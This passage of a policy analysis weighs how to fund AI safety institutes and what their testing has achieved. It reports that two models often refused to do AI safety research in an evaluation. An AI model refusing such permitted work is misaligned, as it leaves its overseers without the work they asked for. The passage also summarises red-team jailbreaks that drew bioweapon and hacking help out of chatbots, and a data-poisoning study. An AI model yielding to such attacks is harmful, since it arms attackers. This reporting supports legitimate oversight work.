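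These figures are assumptions, but the estimate for building and running tests, about $2.7 million per model, can be compared with real costs. The FDA spends about $2.8 million on a standard review of a new drug, according to *Fee Rate for Using a Priority Review Voucher in Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), and NIST's request to Congress implied $2.3 million for each additional CAISI report.

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

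| Assumption | Starting value | Range | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested a year | 20 | 10 to 40 | $80 million to $121 million |
| Dangers tested for | 5 | 3 to 8 | $72 million to $126 million |
| One person's time per test | 6 months | 3 to 12 months | $85 million to $111 million |
| Computing per test | $100,000 | $20,000 to $1 million | $86 million to $184 million |
| Cost per employee | $350,000 | $250,000 to $600,000 | $75 million to $141 million |
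| Size of the research arm | 80 people | 20 to 300 people | $64 million to $204 million |

The total depends most on the size of the research arm, which is the only assumption that can't be estimated from the workload. A government can count the models that need testing, but that count doesn't determine whether it should employ 20 researchers or 300. To justify the larger number, it would need evidence about what the extra research achieves.

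The computing assumption comes next and is probably the most likely to become outdated. If models take on tasks that last days instead of minutes, an attempt could easily cost $200 instead of $20. The assumptions are also multiplied together, so 40 models, eight dangers and $1 million of computing per test would bring the total to $458 million, even if the research arm stayed the same size. An institute would then have to give most models a short screening and save the full set of tests for those that showed a marked gain in ability.

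Working faster also costs more. The FDA estimates that a priority review costs 1.67 times as much as a standard one because it fits ten months of review into six. The FDA has never tracked the cost of priority reviews separately, but published estimates of the multiple range from 1.48 to 2.35. If labs gave the institute similarly little time before each release, the staff cost of testing would rise by about $12 million.

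All this covers only testing, and a regulator would cost more. In fiscal 2024 the FDA spent $1.38 billion in fees on its programme for new drugs and biological products, but only about a fifth of that, $290 million, went on reviewing 76 applications. The rest went on work such as advising companies, overseeing trials, inspecting factories and monitoring drugs after approval. If testing made up the same share of an AI regulator's spending, a regulator that spent $27.5 million on testing would need a budget of about $130 million, not counting any research arm.

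### Fees on labs and a tax on chips

Frontier labs could easily afford the $94 million, which is 0.2 percent of what Anthropic and OpenAI spend on research computing. If the two companies shared it in proportion, Anthropic would pay about $43 million a year and OpenAI about $51 million.

The harder problem is that only a few companies would pay the fees. The FDA collects yearly fees on thousands of products, and the NRC bills the owners of 95 reactors. An AI institute that got half its money from one lab could lose half its staff if that lab merged, moved abroad or persuaded Congress to cut the fee. Its funding would be more secure if Congress set its budget first, as it does for the NRC, and let it keep several months of reserves.

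Charging for each test would also be a mistake while testing is voluntary, because a lab could save money by submitting fewer models. An annual fee, owed whether or not a lab submits models, would remove that incentive. The fee could rise with the amount of computing a lab uses for research above a threshold, so that universities and start-ups pay nothing. The government would need a reliable way to measure research computing. Total computing would be easier to measure, but a fee based on it would charge a lab more just for having more customers.

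Many more payers would share the tax on AI chips that Jones raises as a possibility. If chips account for half of the roughly $1 trillion a year in AI capital expenditure, a tax of 0.02 percent would raise about $100 million, and a tax of 0.2 percent would raise the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley allotted to AI safety. A single country could tax only part of those sales, but the tax would be simple to collect because few companies sell the chips.

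The tax would also be poorly targeted. The leading labs use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so most of the tax would probably fall on other buyers, including scientists who use chips to study proteins. Revenue would fall if the building boom ended, even though institutes would still have models to test. A tax this small would hardly slow AI development. A tax high enough to slow it might raise far more than testing needs, and would have to be justified by the harm from faster development rather than the cost of an institute.

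### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could raise money for safety research without government funding. If every frontier lab had to insure itself against catastrophes, the insurer would collect premiums from all of them and gain from any research that made claims less likely. But insurance weakens a lab's own reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh that effect.

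Insurers can prevent losses by charging careless customers more, making them pay part of each claim, inspecting them, or refusing to cover them. Some have funded safety research. But others have set prices too low to win customers, or encouraged clients to treat safety as a formality and hide information from courts.

Trout therefore favours a narrow insurance requirement that covers only catastrophic harm to outsiders, where labs' other reasons to be careful are weakest. One specialised insurer would cover all the major labs, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Trout doesn't expect labs to set up such an insurer on their own. A lab could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, because it would only be insuring itself. Trout also finds that insurance works best under laws that make the developer liable without proof of fault or place all the liability on one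 party.

A single insurer covering the whole industry has more reason to fund research than competing insurers do, because it receives all the savings from lower claims. Suppose a $100 million research programme would cut expected claims across the industry by $150 million. A mutual that covered every lab would pay for it. If five competing insurers each covered a fifth of the industry, each would save only $30 million from the programme, so none would fund it alone.

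Even a mutual insurer would have a financial reason to prevent only the losses it had to pay. If a disaster costing $1 trillion had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and policies paid out at most $20 billion, the expected harm to society would be $10 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payout would be $200 million, or 2 percent of that. The insurer would fund research that reduced its expected payouts by more than the research cost, and reject much of the research that would be worthwhile for everyone else. A higher limit on payouts would narrow the gap, if the labs could find anyone willing to provide the cover.

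The insurer would also need to know how dangerous each lab's models were before it could set premiums. It could pay a public institute to test them, which would give the institute another source of income, but a mutual's money still comes from the labs.

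## What AI institutes have achieved with their money

*Our 2025 year in review*, by the British institute's director (Beaumont, 2025), reports that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the end of 2025. The American institute, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST. Its budget is about an eighth of the British institute's.

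These counts measure activity, and they aren't comparable because one model can go through several evaluations. Finding where public money has a large effect relative to the amount spent requires looking at what happened after the tests and what kept the institutes from doing more.

### Weaknesses found and fixed

The British institute's red team attacks AI systems to find weak points in their safeguards. In a session that The New York Times watched in spring 2026, team members asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they ran a program that sent it thousands of automated prompts, until the chatbot produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The team also got hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot in only about six hours. It passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

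In 2025 the institute worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test safeguards against biological weapons and found dozens of weaknesses. Some were universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer almost any question it should refuse. Beaumont also reports that an exercise with the security company Gray Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. A total that large probably counts successful attacks, many of which may exploit the same flaw.

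There is no public count of how many of these weaknesses the labs fixed. The best available sign of progress is how long the institute's testers took to find a universal jailbreak. Computer Weekly reported that this rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, although the testers could still get past every system. A delay of several hours will discourage many casual attackers, though it won't stop a determined one.

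The institute can't take all the credit for that improvement, since the labs have their own red teams and reasons to avoid a scandal. It added only the weaknesses that the labs hadn't already found. If it reported 50 to a lab that knew about 30 of them, it added 20. The labs could supply that number without revealing the weaknesses, and it would be much better evidence for a budget request than the number of models tested.

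Some tests are useful because they warn governments, even if no company changes anything. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Models completed about half of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from less than 10 percent two years earlier. By spring 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled hacker, who would usually need 20 hours.

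Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

The institute has also studied problems that labs have less reason to examine. For a paper in *Science*, it ran experiments with more than 76,000 people on how AI persuades. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two Anthropic models often refused to do the safety work. Anthropic had not yet released one of these models, so the institute could study it only because the company had agreed to share it.

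### Hiring from the labs

The British institute's staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, including OpenAI and Google. Its £145,000 salary ceiling is far below what many of them could earn at an AI lab, but high enough for people willing to spend a few years in public service, which some of them call a "tour of duty".

Experienced staff are probably part of the reason the institute broke OpenAI's safeguards and reported on Mythos so quickly. They may also be part of the reason labs keep cooperating. Beaumont credits the quality of the tests. As a director, he has an interest in saying so, but labs have widened their cooperation. In late 2025, Google DeepMind agreed to share data for joint research, including work on monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

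The effect of pay is hard to isolate because the institute also has a larger budget than CAISI, steadier political support and close ties to the security services, and any of these could account for much of the difference.

Higher pay might also keep people longer, but the better argument for it is that it attracts people who find things others would miss. Retention alone would be a weak reason. Suppose the institute raised 100 salaries by £50,000 each, at a cost of £5 million a year, and the average stay rose from two years to four. If newcomers take six months to become productive, the institute would gain 12.5 person-years of useful work annually, at £400,000 each. It could get the same extra work for less by hiring more people.

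Hiring from labs brings conflicts of interest too. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. A rule on shareholdings can address that kind of conflict, but not the one that arises when a tester hopes to work next year for the lab she is testing. Longer contracts or a waiting period before joining a lab would help, though both would make recruitment harder.

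### What CAISSI produced and lost

CAISI received about $26 million in appropriations from October 2023 to the end of April 2026. Even if it spent all of that on its 40 evaluations, they cost an average of about $650,000 each, or $840,000 including the federal loan it has been drawing on. Both figures are well below the $2.3 million that NIST's budget request implies for each additional report, perhaps because some of the evaluations were narrow.

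CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is an example of what the money can buy. CAISI finished the 21-page study of the Chinese model, whose weights anyone can download, about three weeks after the model's release. It judged the model roughly equal to an American one from six months earlier, and in hacking to one from four months earlier. Officials who set export controls on chips need such estimates, and they have good reason not to rely on a company's own account of how far ahead it is.

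The centre lost much of its leadership in 2026. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, ABC News reported. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

CAISI also stopped publishing reports on leading models. In June, Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had reportedly ordered the halt. The order seems not to have covered Chinese models at first, since NIST (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

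The public gets less for the same $10 million when a test isn't published. The test can still lead a company to fix a flaw, but other labs can't learn from it, academics can't check its methods, and customers can't use it to choose a safer product.

Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that officials at the centre have also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that politicians could soften findings to please the industry. Others think the connection could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since being close to the president may help an office get funding but also make it harder to publish bad news.

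More money would not have prevented any of these problems. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish unclassified results within, say, 90 days would cost almost nothing and could add more to the value of the tests than a few million dollars would.

### Early access and the 30-day window

In June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It created a voluntary process for companies to give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, would have a central role. Under the order, agencies must build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. NIST's director takes part, but the NSA's director decides which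 models count as "covered frontier models".

Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, stresses that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian one. Another task, leading a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, went to the Treasury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISSI's duties as leading "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks and working with other agencies on the rest.

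For CAISSI, the order probably meant more models to test and less time for each. Under the assumptions used earlier to estimate an institute's cost, a full set of five tests on one model takes 120 weeks of one person's work. Testing 20 models spread evenly over a year would take about 46 people. But finishing one model in 30 days takes 28 people, and if four labs released models in the same month, the centre would need 112. With 46 testers, it would have to run fewer tests, borrow staff or ask labs to wait.

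The workload is hard to know because the administration has kept the details of its testing framework secret. It finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to American models, and its £60 million a year would buy much less.

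It's also doubtful how voluntary the system is. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that these steps amount to licensing without a law to authorise it. The centre often criticises the administration, but the sequence of events supports its point that other labs had reason to take the request seriously.

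The government's legal power is weaker than those events suggest. In May, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration had no authority to require vetting before release, and proposed a voluntary system like the one it adopted. Just Security likewise argues that courts would quickly block a permit scheme that had no basis in law. Export controls gave the government a way to stop particular models, but not a standing right to inspect every new one. Officials who rely on these controls can also treat similar companies differently.

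### Oversight that the labs arrange

AI labs have meanwhile given private organisations internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors, each working within an agreed scope.

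METR says it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. In August 2026, it reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments from donors over six months. That is nearly as much as the British institute receives in a year, although the donors may spread their payments over several years.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can hold back findings | What happens if a lab refuses |
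|---|---|---|---|
| METR inside Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report | METR loses its access |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Donors, in METR's case | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | The assessors lose their access |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Probably the companies | No public rule | No penalty |
| British institute | Taxpayers | The institute and the British government | The institute has no power to insist |
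| CAISSI | Taxpayers | The administration | No general power to insist, though the government has used export controls |

The accord is the weakest of the five. It commits six companies to audits, but the president said he wanted "tremendous self-policing", and ABC News found that his administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies.

METR's first months inside Anthropic have already produced useful findings. In November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so readers have to trust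 METR's judgement of that evidence.

Redaction is often reasonable, since the details could help a rival or a criminal, but the company under review decides what to redact. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies approved which non-public information could appear. A public body could leave that decision to a judge or an official with no stake in the company. But governments suppress findings too, as CAISSI's year shows, so public ownership helps only if the law protects the testers from politicians as well as companies.

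A public body with legal powers could also examine a lab that doesn't want to take part. Private assessors examine only the labs that invite them, and careful labs are more likely to do so than careless ones. If five labs build frontier models and only the three most careful admit assessors, adding assessors at those three would still leave the two labs that most need an outside check unexamined.

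### Tests that need classified knowledge

A lab can hire biologists and hackers, but it can't buy what an intelligence agency knows about particular weapons programmes or a rival state's defences. Public money spent on tests that use this knowledge therefore probably displaces very little private spending.

Britain has built its institute around this advantage. Beaumont used to be a senior AI officer at GCHQ, the country's electronic intelligence agency, and GCHQ's director sat on the institute's advisory board, according to UK AISI. The institute shares some research only with security agencies and companies. Outsiders can't check how much harm these tests have prevented, so the main support for their value is the argument that nobody else could run them.

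In the United States, CAISSI's legal responsibilities limit it here more than its budget does. The NSA runs the classified measurements of hacking ability, and doubling CAISSI's budget wouldn't change that. Money would help more with biological and chemical weapons, where CAISSI works with the Energy and Homeland Security departments, because secure laboratories and staff with security clearances are expensive.

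### Independent verification

There is strong evidence that outside checks find problems. The British institute has found major gaps in every leading model it tested, and METR corrected Anthropic's account of its own progress.

Access is usually the limit on what an institute can achieve, and extra money can't buy information that a lab won't provide. In some respects METR seems to see more than the British institute. The labs in its risk report gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, and information about how they monitored AI internally. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. The British institute's researchers receive no information about how leading models are trained, according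 to The New York Times.

Models with downloadable weights are an exception, because a tester can run them without anyone's permission. METR tested DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models without the involvement of either Chinese company. For downloadable models, a larger testing budget leads directly to more testing.

Legal authority would let the other institutes achieve more with the same public money. If an institute can examine only half the models it wants to, a law giving it access to the rest could double the value of its testing team without a new hire. The EU's AI Office can already demand information from companies, while the American bill on CAISSI would leave testing voluntary.

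Handling unreleased models securely does depend on money. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave them access to public models in one, and probed METR's public systems in the other. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But outside testers who hold unreleased models will be attractive targets, and small organisations may struggle to protect themselves against a foreign intelligence service.

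### Shared tools and standards

The British institute gives away Inspect, its software for running tests on AI models, along with related tools for hacking tests and for research on controlling untrustworthy models. Beaumont says governments, companies and universities around the world use them. He calls them the most widely used evaluation tools with government backing, but few such tools exist, and there is no breakdown of how many users rely on them for serious work.

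Free software is a good candidate for public money because one team's work can serve everyone. Suppose a public tool built by ten engineers costs $3.5 million a year and saves 40 organisations $250,000 each, or $10 million in all. If 30 of those organisations could have used an equally good free private tool, the public one saves only $2.5 million, which is less than it costs. A government should therefore pay for software that private developers haven't supplied.

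Government agencies can test AI models with secret questions. If questions become public, developers may train on them, and a high score no longer shows much. In July 2026 NIST launched a voluntary service that tests models on data they have not seen before, beginning with image analysis, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). A lab has little reason to let a competitor hold the questions, but it might let a neutral agency do so.

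Money and skilled staff are the main limits on building tools, and the sums involved are small. Standards also need regulators, insurers or large customers to insist on them, because labs can ignore voluntary ones.

### Research with no product value

UK AISI announced that its Alignment Project had grown from £15 million to £27 million by February 2026 as new partners joined, and that it had chosen 60 projects in its first round. If the £27 million pays for those projects alone, the average is £450,000 each.

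The growth shows that a government can organise a fund that others will join, which saves them from having to find and judge projects themselves. It doesn't show that each public pound attracted 80 pence from others, because the original £15 million already included outside support, some of the new money may be public, and the partners might have funded similar research anyway.

The institute's grant programmes together attracted thousands of proposals, so money is probably what limits this research now, although there would be too few good researchers if funding grew several times larger. Legal authority matters little for this work, but some projects need access to a lab's models. For example, the institute's study of poisoned training data, in which a small amount of corrupted data planted a hidden weakness in a model, depended on working with Anthropic.

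Of the five areas, this one has the weakest evidence of results, because the projects are new. The case for expecting little displacement is also strongest here.

### Computing for academics

In June 2026 the House science committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. This federal computing programme for academics began as a pilot in 2024. The bill's sponsor, Obernolte, told the committee that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, Roll Call reported.

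If an hour on an advanced chip costs $3, the programme's $30 million for fiscal 2026 would buy at most 10 million hours, enough to run about 1,100 chips all year. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million such chips at the end of 2025. Academics could use 1,100 chips to study downloadable models, look for hidden behaviour and repeat other people's experiments, but not to train a frontier model.

More money would buy more computing, but how much of it went to safety would depend on the rules for allocating time on the system. If researchers used 10 percent of their time for safety work, $30 million would fund $3 million of safety computing. Reserving a third of the time for safety would raise that to $10 million without a larger appropriation, if there were enough good proposals. Even then, more computing alone wouldn't let academics study the inner workings of the leading closed models, because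 only the labs can grant that access.
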